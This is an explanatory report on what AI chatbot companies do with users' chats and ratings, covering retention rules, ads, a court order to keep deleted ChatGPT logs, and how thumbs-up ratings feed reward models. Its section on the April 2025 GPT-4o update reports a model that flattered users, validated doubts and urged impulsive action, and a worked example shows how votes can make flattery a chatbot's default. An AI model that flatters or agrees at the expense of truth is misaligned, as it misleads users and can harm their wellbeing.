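The current rules differ most in how long the companies keep chats. The table draws on OpenAI's help pages, Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, and Anthropic's earlier announcements. Each date is when the rule took effect or when the company last stated it.

| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Training on personal accounts | Yes, unless the user opts out (March 2026) | Yes, unless the user turns it off (October 2025) |
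| Training on business accounts | No, unless the organisation opts in (December 2026) | The 2025 change to training does not apply to them (October 2025) |
| Where to opt out | Data controls in the settings (December 2026) | A setting in the user's account (August 2025) |
| Storage if the user allows training | Until the user deletes the chat (November 2026) | Five years for data used to improve Claude (October 2025) |
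| Storage if the user opts out | Until the user deletes the chat (November 2026) | A 30-day retention period (August 2025) |
| Human review | For abuse, support, legal matters and, without an opt-out, model improvement (December 2026) | Yes, as Anthropic confirmed to Cox (2026) |
| Temporary or incognito chats | No training, but OpenAI may keep a copy for 30 days for safety (December 2026) | No training under the user's general permission (2026) |
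| Advertising | On the Free and Go plans (since February 2026) | None (July 2026) |

ChatGPT's training setting doesn't affect how long an ordinary chat stays in the account. A user who opts out of training but never deletes anything could still have the same conversations on OpenAI's servers ten years later. At Anthropic, the choice about training also decides the retention period, which is five years for users who allow training and 30 days for those who don't.

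Anthropic presumably counts the 30 days from when a user deletes a chat, since Claude users can reopen and search old conversations. Anthropic says deleting a conversation also keeps it out of future training, which lets users who allow training withhold a single chat.

OpenAI users can opt out of training by changing a setting in ChatGPT or by submitting a "do not train on my content" request through a separate privacy website. In March 2026, OpenAI explained that the website request also covered Sora, its video product, while the ChatGPT setting did not. Someone who switched off training only in ChatGPT could therefore reasonably assume that OpenAI would no longer train on anything they made, when it could still train on their Sora videos.

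### How the rules changed in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, Anthropic announced a policy change that would let it train on chats and coding sessions from Free, Pro and Max users who allowed this, and keep the data for five years. It moved the start date from 28 September to 8 October. It also keeps ratings and other feedback for five years.

Anthropic presents its 2025 policy change as a choice that users make. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because Anthropic may now train on chats unless the user disables the setting. Both descriptions are accurate, but Wheeler's is more useful to someone who never looks at the settings. A Claude user who read the policy in July 2025 would have learned that Anthropic did not train on chats without explicit permission. By the end of the year, that could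 have been false for the same user's account.

Anthropic revised its policy twice more in 2026. In January it added a link to a separate policy on health data from connected apps. In July it gave more detail about longer tasks, connected services, and age and identity checks, and repeated that it does not sell users' data and that Claude has no ads. Anthropic mentioned no change to the training default in its summaries of these revisions.

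Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to help choose the ads and posts they see on its social networks. A chat about hiking could lead to an ad for boots on Instagram, even if no model is trained on the conversation.

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the ads appear below replies on the Free plan and the cheaper paid plan, Go, but not on Plus, Pro or business accounts. Subscribers on the ad-free plans are therefore partly right if they think that paying limits what the company does with what they type.

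If a free user asks ChatGPT how to get to the coast on Saturday, OpenAI's advertising system can use the subject of the chat to place a hotel ad under the reply. If the user has left personalised ads on, the system can also use past chats and memories, such as a note that they travel with a dog. Turning personalisation off stops it from using past chats and memories, but it can still choose ads based on the current chat. The user can avoid ads by paying for Plus or Pro, or by accepting a lower message limit on the free plan.

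Users who believe that OpenAI doesn't share their chats with advertisers are correct. Advertisers receive totals, such as how many people saw or clicked on an ad. OpenAI also keeps ads away from conversations about health, mental health and politics. However, a user's chats can still affect which ads they see.

To advertise itself elsewhere, OpenAI also gives marketing partners identifiers and some basic facts, such as whether someone has signed up for the free version. Users can stop this sharing with another control, called Marketing Privacy. Opting out of training doesn't turn off either kind of advertising.

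### What a review of six companies found

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared what the main American companies disclosed about chats. The Stanford team chose Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI because all six belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. This left out xAI, the maker of Grok.

The researchers started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links to documents about the chatbot. They also opened a new account with each chatbot and collected any policies linked during sign-up or in its settings. This gave them 28 documents. They marked passages by hand, using categories based mainly on California's privacy law, with some from European law and some of their own for AI training. A second team member checked each person's work. The team did not use language models for the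 analysis because of the risk of errors.

Their main results on training and storage follow. The entry for Anthropic's training default reflects the change the company announced that August.

| May 2025 | Trains on chats by default | Offers an opt-out | Keeps chats indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Not specified | Not specified | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No |
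| Meta | Yes | Not specified | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The "no" entries can still mean years of storage. Google kept Gemini chats for 18 months by default, which users could change to three or 36 months. It kept chats for three years if a human reviewer had read them. King and colleagues write that all six companies appeared to keep some data indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks. Their table must therefore refer to ordinary chats.

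The companies also differed in what other data they used and what they left out. Microsoft excluded the contents of uploaded files and said it removed names, phone numbers and other identifiers and blurred faces in images. It also used data from its search engine, Bing, and its news site, MSN. Meta used public posts and photo captions from its social networks but excluded private messages. King and colleagues found no statement from Amazon, Google or Meta about whether they removed personal information from chats before training.

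Privacy could also fail during human review. Contractors who read chats for Meta told journalists that they routinely saw identifying information, and the journalists identified at least one person from the material.

King and colleagues conclude that all six companies appear to train on chats by default. That is probably right, but the evidence is weaker for Amazon than for the others. Amazon's written policies did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice inside its chatbot, Nova, saying Amazon might use interactions to improve its AI models. Their table nevertheless lists Amazon as "not specified".

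The paper contradicts itself in other places. The text says that Google gave no clear way to opt out, but the table lists one. The text also says that Amazon allowed users aged 13 and over, while the table says it did not allow teenagers. A footnote describes Anthropic's change as a move from opt-out to opt-in, the reverse of what happened. These errors don't undermine the general finding, but they make individual entries less reliable.

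A more basic limit is that a privacy policy states what a company may do, not what it actually does. A company that writes "We may use your content" could be training on nearly every chat or on one in a thousand. Omissions are also hard to interpret, since a company could remove personal details before training without mentioning it in the policy. The researchers acknowledge that companies might describe such practices elsewhere, but reasonably ask why users should have to look there.

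People misunderstand the rules partly because they are scattered across several documents. To find out what OpenAI did with chats, the researchers had to read its main privacy policy, an addendum on data processing and four pages of questions and answers. In nearly every case, the secondary documents described practices that the main policy left out, so a user could read a company's whole privacy policy and still miss something important about training.

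King and colleagues also describe a two-tier system in which ordinary consumers must protect themselves, while paying customers have privacy by default. "Paying" is slightly misleading, because the default privacy comes with a business contract, and people who pay for a personal subscription must still protect themselves.

### The court order to keep deleted chats

For a few months in 2025, even users who knew OpenAI's rules had the wrong idea of what happened when they deleted a chat. The New York Times had sued OpenAI in December 2023, claiming that the company had copied its articles to train its models and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduced them. The newspaper and other publishers wanted to search users' conversations for examples, but OpenAI was deleting some of those conversations.

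In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence, refused to order OpenAI to keep everything. She asked instead whether it could separate the chats that users wanted deleted, or make them anonymous. OpenAI objected that users had asked for deletion and that many privacy laws protected such requests. By May it still had not said whether it would preserve the chats without an order. On 13 May, *Order* (Wang, 2025) required OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even when a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

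OpenAI appealed, saying the order conflicted with its promises to users. The company had a point, because almost none of these users had anything to do with the lawsuit. The publishers also had a strong argument, since a chat that is deleted after 30 days cannot be used as evidence a year later. In June, District Judge Sidney Stein refused to overturn the order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports his reasoning that some users might want to delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

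The order did not cover everyone, and its effects depended on the type of account and the user's location:

| Whose data | From May to September 2025 | After the order ended |
|---|---|---|
| Free, Plus, Pro and Team users, and most businesses using OpenAI's models in their own products | OpenAI had to keep deleted data | New deletions followed the normal rules, but OpenAI kept what it had already set aside |
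| The same groups in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom | OpenAI had to keep deleted data | OpenAI no longer had to keep even the data it had set aside |
| Enterprise and Edu customers, and those with Zero Data Retention | Not covered | No change |
| Accounts linked to 89 listed web domains, most of them news sites | OpenAI had to keep deleted data | OpenAI agreed to go on preserving their data, wherever the users were |

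The duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025. The parties had agreed on this, and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York approved it on 9 October in its *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI said later that month that it was still storing the data from April to September 2025 separately. Only a small legal and security team could open it, and only to meet legal obligations. The period probably begins in April because chats deleted in mid-April were still within their 30-day retention period when Wang issued the order.

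OpenAI's deletion promise has an exception for legal reasons, so complying with the order did not technically break the promise. But a user who read that exception would probably have imagined a subpoena about one suspect, not an order covering millions of people.

Whether OpenAI kept everything it should have is also disputed. The News Plaintiffs allege that it continued to delete chats after the order, including more than a million that it had to replace in a sample prepared for the case. They were asking the court to punish OpenAI, so this is one side's account. If they are right, some deleted chats disappeared on schedule even while the order was in force.

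### The chats that went to the publishers' lawyers

The sample was separate from the store of deleted chats, though people often confuse the two. It contained 20 million conversations. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), OpenAI drew them at random from those held between December 2022 and November 2024. Enterprise, Edu, Business and API customers were not affected. People who had left their old chats in their accounts were the most exposed.

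The publishers had asked for 120 million conversations and accepted 20 million as a first step. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample and hand over only chats involving the publishers' work. Wang rejected this, and Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Stein also rejected OpenAI's argument that handing over the logs would invade users' privacy.

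The size of the sample makes it likely that many regular users had a chat in it. OpenAI had told the court that it held "many, many billions" of conversations. Suppose the true figure was 20 billion. The chance of any one conversation being chosen was then one in 1,000, and for someone with 500 conversations from those two years, the chance that the sample included at least one was

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{1000}\right)^{500}\approx 0.39$$

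or about two in five. With 100 billion conversations, it would have been about one in ten.

OpenAI removed or masked personal details before giving the lawyers access, and OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* describes controls to stop them from copying irrelevant material. The first version of the data, delivered in December 2025, had more than 19 billion redactions, or almost 1,000 per conversation. Wang called it unusable, and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January. The episode shows how hard it is to hide everything that might identify someone and still leave a conversation that others can study.

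In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the logs dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows such lawsuits, quotes her instruction that the two sides agree on a way to remove identifying details and protect users' privacy.

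According to the publishers, OpenAI had put together these collections of stored chats for Project Giraffe, its internal work on whether ChatGPT was repeating copyrighted text. Few users would think of this use, since OpenAI's employees were examining what a model had already written rather than training a new one.

OpenAI says that Anthropic also handed over five million of its users' conversations in another case, and that both Wang and The New York Times cited this to support the demand. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that in early November 2026 the two sides were still waiting for a ruling on whether the case could be decided without a trial.

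### What an opt-out does not stop

None of the court's orders depended on whether a user had opted out of training. Opting out doesn't delete the chat, so a court can still demand it. OpenAI's policy also allows disclosure without a court order, for instance to prevent fraud or protect people's safety, or if the company decides "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms.

OpenAI also continues to monitor content for illegal activity and misuse after a user opts out of model improvement. People may still read that user's chats for any of the company's other reasons. OpenAI may keep even temporary chats for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

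Anthropic may train on some chats from users who have opted out. Wheeler notes that the company can still process some of their content. According to ConductAtlas, a website that summarises companies' terms, Anthropic's January 2026 policy lets it train on chats that it has flagged for safety review or that users have submitted as feedback. These are probably a small share of chats, but a flagged chat could easily be one the user especially wanted to keep private.

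OpenAI promises not to train on new conversations after a user opts out, but this promise does not cover older ones. Suppose a ChatGPT user mentions the appointment with Dr Rossi in January, opts out in March and deletes the chat in June. The opt-out does not clearly protect the January message. The deletion removes the chat from OpenAI's systems by July, unless the company has to keep it or separated a copy from the account before then. If OpenAI used the message in a training run in the spring, neither step changes the resulting model.

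If the same user had opted out before mentioning Dr Rossi, OpenAI would have promised from the start not to train on the message. It would still have stored the chat until the user deleted it in June, and a court could have ordered the company to keep it longer.

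## The belief that ratings teach the chatbot

ChatGPT's ordinary replies come with thumbs up and thumbs down buttons. Sometimes ChatGPT instead shows two replies to the same message and asks which one the user prefers. *Stupid Feature*, a complaint on OpenAI's user forum, quotes the request: "Your choice will help make ChatGPT better." Users who believe this will conclude that ratings teach the chatbot, which is largely true.

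Eight of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed held a version of this belief, thinking of their input as a sign of quality. The interviewees' theory resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of replies. OpenAI used RLHF for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

However, the interviewers asked about everything people type, so the group of eight isn't limited to people who believe the rating buttons teach the chatbot. It would also include someone who thinks the company infers dissatisfaction from a rephrased question.

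Other users believe the opposite. In *What's the purpose of thumbs up/down feedback?*, another thread on the forum, one user dismisses the buttons as a "customer service feel good" feature that OpenAI doesn't directly use for training. But OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published in spring 2025 after an update went wrong, that it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to teach its models how to behave. The user's guess is still reasonable, since users never see what happens to their ratings.

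### Stored answers and verdicts without content

Some of the eight expected the system to reuse well-rated answers for similar questions. A company could build a chatbot that way, but ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write a new reply each time. Anthropic says its models cannot access their training data after training, so Claude has no collection of well-rated answers to pick from.

Suppose thousands of users give a thumbs up to replies that answer the question first and explain afterwards. If the system reused stored answers, only people with similar questions would benefit. Under RLHF, even a question nobody has asked before can get a reply that begins with the answer, because training changes how the model replies in general.

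The interviewees' other mistake, thinking that a rating passes on no content, matters more for privacy. A company needs the text as well as the rating, because a thumbs up is useless without the reply it refers to, and the reply makes little sense without the question. A later model could memorise some of that text. Two of the eight found this risk hard to imagine, even after the interviewers explained memorisation.

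### What pressing the button sends

All three companies collect the conversation along with the rating, and all three may train on it even if the user has opted out. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* states this for both a thumbs up and a thumbs down. Anthropic says in its help pages that it "may" train on feedback, but in the British version of its consumer terms, in force since October 2025, it says that it "will" train on the material if the user gives feedback, even after an opt-out.

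| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes with the rating | The entire conversation | The entire conversation, including the user's custom styles and preferences | The conversation, including uploaded files |
| Content from connected apps | Not specified | Only if someone copied it into the chat | Included if Gemini used it |
| Training after an opt-out | Possible | Yes, under the consumer terms | Possible |
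| Storage | No separate period for rated chats | Up to five years | Up to three years |

Rating a chat can extend how long a company keeps it. If a Claude user doesn't allow training, Anthropic usually keeps a chat for 30 days. If that user gives a thumbs up or down, Anthropic keeps the chat for five years, the period its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* sets for feedback. Anthropic does not combine the feedback with the user's other conversations.

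Google may collect more than the conversation the user rated. When someone who has turned off Gemini's Keep activity setting submits feedback, Google also collects context that can include the last 24 hours of their chats, which it would normally keep for only 72 hours. If the user mentions the appointment with Dr Rossi in the morning and marks a recipe as a "Good response" in the evening, the message about the doctor could go to Google's reviewers with the recipe. According to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, specially trained teams review feedback, and Google keeps it disconnected from the user's account.

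OpenAI lets organisations with business accounts decide whether to share feedback. At Anthropic, an employee can make this decision without realising it, because Anthropic may train on a business chat if someone presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. The owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can prevent this by switching the buttons off for everyone.

The companies treat pressing the rating button as a choice to share the conversation. That is defensible, because the rating would be useless without the conversation. But someone who believes they are sending only a rating has not knowingly made that choice, especially if they have already opted out of training.

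### How a choice becomes a score

A company can use ratings without training on them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the A/B tests the company runs before releasing an update. OpenAI gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between replies and usage with those for the old version. The comparison helps the company choose between two finished models but doesn't change the weights of either. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that some applications use people's choices only for such comparisons, while others train future models on them.

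A company usually needs a second model to train a chatbot on ratings. During reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes more new replies than people can judge, so the company trains a reward model on past judgements to score them. OpenAI built the reward model for the original ChatGPT from the rankings of paid trainers, who compared several replies to the same message. According to Lambert, professionals still produce the datasets for the most popular models, so users' ratings supplement paid work.

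For a choice between two replies, A and B, the standard formula is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B \mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Here x is the conversation so far, and r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two replies. According to the formula, if the scores are equal, each reply has a 50% chance of being chosen. If A leads by one point, its chance is 73%, and if it leads by two, 88%. The training error for one vote is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the reply the person chose. Reducing this error over many votes raises the scores of the kinds of reply that people tend to choose.

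The formula depends only on the difference between the scores, which partly answers one complaint in *Stupid Feature*, that ChatGPT often offered two wrong answers and forced a choice between them. Lambert explains that the chosen reply only has to be better than the alternative, and that a model can learn from the comparison even when both are wrong. But the company cannot learn the right answer from the vote. The other complaint, that two replies differed only in a capital letter, is harder to answer because a choice between near-identical replies provides very little information.

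A thumb rates a single reply, so there is no second score to subtract. A simple predictor would be

$$P(\text{thumbs up} \mid x, y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s(x,y)}}$$

where y is the reply and s is its score. A score of 0 means that a thumbs up and a thumbs down are equally likely among people who rate the reply, and a score of 2.2 means a 90% chance of a thumbs up. OpenAI has not explained what form its own predictor takes. There are also methods that skip the separate predictor and train the chatbot directly on replies marked good or bad. Lambert gives the example of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, named after two psychologists who studied how people make decisions.

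The reward model's score is usually only one of several. OpenAI also rewards replies for being correct, helpful, safe and consistent with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. In the simplest arrangement, the total reward is a weighted sum:

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n$$

Each r is one signal, such as correctness or predicted thumbs ratings, and each w is the weight the company gives that signal, so the company decides how much users' ratings count. These weights are settings for the training run, not the weights inside the model.

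### One vote and a shared tendency

Suppose a chatbot asked to comment on a business plan gives either flattery or plain criticism, and currently flatters 10% of the time. The company shows pairs of replies to about 10,000 users and trains a reward model on their votes. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference in score that best fits the votes is the natural logarithm of the ratio of votes for flattery to votes for criticism.

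The company then trains the chatbot on this reward, with a penalty for moving too far from its old behaviour. If the training finds the best balance between the two, the odds of a flattering reply change as follows:

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}}=\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}}\times e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$$

Here p is the chance of a flattering reply, A is flattery, B is criticism, and β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. With an invented but fairly weak penalty of β = 0.1, the results are:

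| Votes for flattery | Votes for criticism | Difference in score | Flattering replies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 10% |
| 5,001 | 5,000 | 0.0002 | 10.02% |
| 6,000 | 4,000 | 0.41 | 86% |

One extra vote for flattery adds two flattering replies in every 10,000, which nobody would notice. But when many people share a modest preference for flattery, it goes from an occasional habit to the chatbot's normal behaviour. Even then, each of the 6,000 people in the last row made almost no difference individually, since removing any one vote would lower the result by only about 0.02 percentage points.

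Flattery also ends up in far more than 60% of replies, even though only 60% of voters chose it, because training favors replies with a high reward and doesn't preserve the split among voters. The size of the effect depends on the penalty. With β = 1, the same votes would raise flattery only from 10% to 14%. Other reward signals could also limit flattery. A single vote might have more effect on a subject that hardly anyone else had rated.

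Flattery is a realistic example, because people tend to prefer replies that agree with them. Lambert describes sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery at the expense of truth, as a known bias in preference data. He mentions a question inspired by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, about whether someone other than the prompt's writer should judge the reply. A company can arrange this with paid reviewers, but users who rate replies in their own chats are always judging a chatbot that may be flattering them.

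### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Its main model was GPT-4o, and OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since releasing it in May 2024. The next update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. They were meant to make better use of memory, newer data and users' feedback, and one added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT.

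OpenAI had reason to expect this signal to help, since a thumbs down usually means something has gone wrong. But the company came to believe that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the weighted sum above, each new term reduces the main signal's share of the total, even if its weight stays the same. Users' feedback also sometimes favoured agreeable replies, which probably made the sycophancy worse.

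OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Its standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally gave good results, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. Some experts who tried the model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

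In the A/B test, however, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI had to choose between those results and its testers' unease, and it released the update. Users' approval could therefore push the model in the same direction twice, first as a reward during training and then as a reason to release the result. If people give a thumbs up to flattery, an A/B test that counts those ratings will tend to favour a flattering model, so it is a poor check on training that used the same kind of rating.

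OpenAI began releasing the new version of ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The update flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could endanger users' mental health and encourage them to depend on the chatbot emotionally. It also admitted that it had not paid enough attention to how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

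By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed ChatGPT's standing instructions, which reduced much of the harm without altering any weights. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. Users' complaints helped get the update withdrawn, but OpenAI fixed the chatbot by returning to an older set of weights rather than by training the new version on thumbs-down ratings.

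OpenAI published a short explanation, then a longer one on 2 May. In the first, it said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Willison had found this explanation "relatively thin", but in a blog post with the same title as the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, he compared the longer one to a good report on a service outage.

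Neither account shows how much of the change came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, attributes the sycophancy specifically to overtraining on those ratings. OpenAI was more cautious in its second account, calling its explanation an early assessment and saying that each of the combined changes may have played a part. It added that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases. To isolate the effect of the ratings, OpenAI would have had to train the same update without them and compare the two models, but it reported no such comparison.

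The episode is still the best-documented case of users' ratings helping to change a mass-market chatbot. The company that trained the model says it used the ratings as a reward and believes they probably contributed to the change. The episode also shows why it is misleading to think of rating as teaching. People who pressed thumbs up were approving individual replies, and few of them probably meant to ask for a chatbot that encouraged strangers' impulsive decisions.

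### What the companies promised and what they now disclose

In its first account, OpenAI promised to change how it collected and used feedback, giving much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This is a sensible response to flattery, which may please users at first but serve them badly later. But a thumbs-up or thumbs-down records only the immediate reaction, and OpenAI did not explain how it would measure satisfaction over a longer period. It also promised to let users choose among default personalities and influence their own conversations with real-time feedback. Real-time feedback would be closer to what many people may already imagine the rating buttons do.

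The promises in the second account were mostly about testing:

- OpenAI would treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to stop a release, even when A/B tests looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to the release process and give more weight to the judgement of people who try the model by hand.
- In some cases, it would let volunteers try a new version and comment on it before the general release.
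- It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI did not promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its help pages in late 2026 still allow training on rated conversations, as do those of Anthropic and Google. Google also asks people who use Google AI Studio, its tool for developers, to vote between replies, and it records all the options they saw. This is the information needed to fit a Bradley–Terry model. Google says it uses this feedback to improve its products and machine learning technologies, which could mean training on the votes or only counting them.

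None of the three companies appears to have published how much weight it now gives to users' ratings. Someone who presses thumbs up in December 2026 can find out that the company may train on the conversation, but not whether it has or whether the rating affected the reward.

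## Whether these beliefs change trust, and whether explanation corrects them

People can trust a chatbot's answers without trusting the company that runs it, and vice versa. A user who thinks ChatGPT has learned from a correction may rely too much on its next answer. Someone who thinks OpenAI trains on everything regardless of its promises may rely on the answers just as much, but won't believe the settings page. Researchers have run many experiments on trust in answers, but there is much less evidence on trust in what companies say about training.

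### Trust in a system that learns from its mistakes

The best evidence on trust comes from forecasting software rather than chatbots. People who see a program make a mistake often stop following its advice, even when it predicts better than a person would. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. One proposed reason is that people expect a program to repeat its mistakes but expect a human expert to learn.

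An online experiment with 452 Americans tested this explanation. Participants played a call-centre manager and estimated how many calls would come in on a given day. They had eight practice rounds, and the accuracy of their ninth estimate decided their bonus. An adviser, described as either an industry expert or prediction software, also gave an estimate. Some participants met the adviser only in the ninth round, while the others saw its estimates and the true figures throughout the practice. In one version, the adviser's errors stayed at around 5.5%. In another, they fell from 12% to about 4.5%, as if the adviser were learning.

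The researchers measured how far people moved from their first estimate towards the adviser's:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{adviser's estimate}-\text{first estimate}}$$

If a participant first guesses 5,000 calls and the adviser suggests 6,000, a final estimate of 5,000 gives a weight of 0%, and 6,000 gives 100%. The averages were:

| What participants had seen of the adviser | Software | Industry expert |
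|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| Errors that stayed about the same | 39.9% | 64.2% |
| Errors that shrank | 63.6% | 54.9% |

The software lost almost half its influence when people had watched it make steady errors, but kept most of it when they had watched it improve. Yet the improving software had been slightly less accurate over the eight rounds, with an average error of 6.3% against 5.5%, and no more accurate in the last round. People were apparently responding to the improvement itself. The human expert gained no influence from improving, perhaps because people already assume that experts learn.

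In seven preregistered studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022, *How to overcome algorithm aversion*) similarly found that consumers often avoided algorithms because they assumed algorithms could not learn from mistakes. Highlighting an algorithm's ability to learn made consumers more willing to use it.

Labelling an algorithm as "learning" can have a similar effect. Chacon, Kausel and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing algorithm aversion*, ran five studies with 1,167 participants, who had a financial incentive to do well at tasks involving money or health. People used an algorithm more when it had this label. Once the advice passed a certain level of accuracy, further improvement also increased the use of labelled algorithms more than the use of unlabelled ones.

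However, Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, found that consumers forgive a brand less for an algorithm's error when the algorithm uses machine learning. This is compatible with the forecasting result, because the forecasting participants were deciding whether to take more advice, while these consumers were deciding how much to blame a brand for harm. Someone could well keep using a system because it learns and still blame its maker more when it fails.

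### What people may expect after correcting a chatbot

People who relied more on the forecasting adviser were responding to real improvement from round to round. A chatbot that follows a correction within one conversation also seems to improve, but the improvement lasts only while the correction is in its context window. If the forecasting results carry over to chatbots, a user who has just corrected an error might trust the chatbot again on a question it is likely to get wrong later.

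Experiments with chatbots have tested parts of this idea. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake, such as citing an article that did not exist. A fictional user pointed out the mistake, and participants chose between two apologies, each followed by a successful repair. They generally preferred apologies that explained the mistake, but had no clear preference when the mistake was the invented citation. The researchers coded about 10% of participants' reasons for a factual error, and 14% for the invented citation, as a belief that AI can improve over time.

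Those figures are low, but participants were explaining why they preferred an apology, and the conversations ended with Alice satisfied. The researchers did not ask participants directly whether the chatbot would learn, or whether they expected it to avoid the same mistake in a new chat or with somebody else.

A short description can also change how people judge a chatbot. For *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI* (2023), Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues had 310 people talk for about half an hour with an AI companion for mental health. Beforehand, the researchers told some participants that the AI cared about them, others that it had no motives, and the rest that it would try to deceive them. The software did not depend on the description. In each group, half talked to a system based on GPT-3 and half to a version of ELIZA, a much simpler program from the 1960s.

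According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of people who were told the AI was caring believed it, as did 79% of those told it was neutral, but only 44% of those told it was manipulative. People told it was caring also rated its mental health advice as more effective. Those who believed it cared wrote to it more positively, and it replied more positively in turn. These effects were stronger with the GPT-3 system than with ELIZA.

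The descriptions were about motives, so the experiment did not test what happens when a company tells people that its chatbot learns from them. But if one sentence about caring can raise ratings of the same advice, a sentence about learning plausibly could too, especially since labeling forecasting software as "learning" has a similar effect.

Users often have no good way to tell when their trust is misplaced. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then had them discuss five with a chatbot. One version always argued for the correct answer, one did so half the time, and one always argued for the wrong answer. In some experiments, participants saw the correct answer after each conversation.

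With that feedback, people followed the helpful chatbot 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without it, they followed the helpful one 38% of the time and the one that was always wrong 48%. After four conversations with a chatbot that was wrong every time, people were not noticeably more careful in the fifth. Their reliance tended to start high and fall only when they saw evidence of mistakes, rather than start low and grow as a chatbot proved helpful.

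The questions were deliberately hard, and students in a preliminary test got only 47% of them right, so people would probably be harder to mislead on subjects they know well. Jones and colleagues did not ask whether participants thought the chatbot was learning, but their results suggest that users who cannot check a chatbot's answers cannot tell from the conversation alone whether it has improved.

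Suppose a nurse corrects a chatbot's answer about how to store a medicine, sees the right answer later in the same chat, and concludes that the error is now fixed for everyone. The nurse might recommend the chatbot to a colleague, who opens a new chat and gets the original error. Having never seen the mistake, the colleague has no particular reason to check the answer. This is an inference from the forecasting experiments and the way in-context learning works, and no study appears to have tested it.

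The belief could also reduce trust. Someone who thinks ChatGPT learns immediately from everybody may worry that strangers are teaching it nonsense, as many people believe happened to Tay. To find out which effect is larger, researchers could let people correct a chatbot's error, tell half of them that it learns from corrections and half that it does not, and then compare how often each group checks the same fact in a new chat.

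### Why some people don't believe the companies

In December 2023, many Dropbox customers became convinced that the company was passing their private files to OpenAI to train its models. Dropbox had added AI features that could summarise a document or answer questions about it, and it sent text to OpenAI when a customer used one. Some customers concluded that their files were being used for training after they found a "third-party AI" setting already switched on in their accounts.

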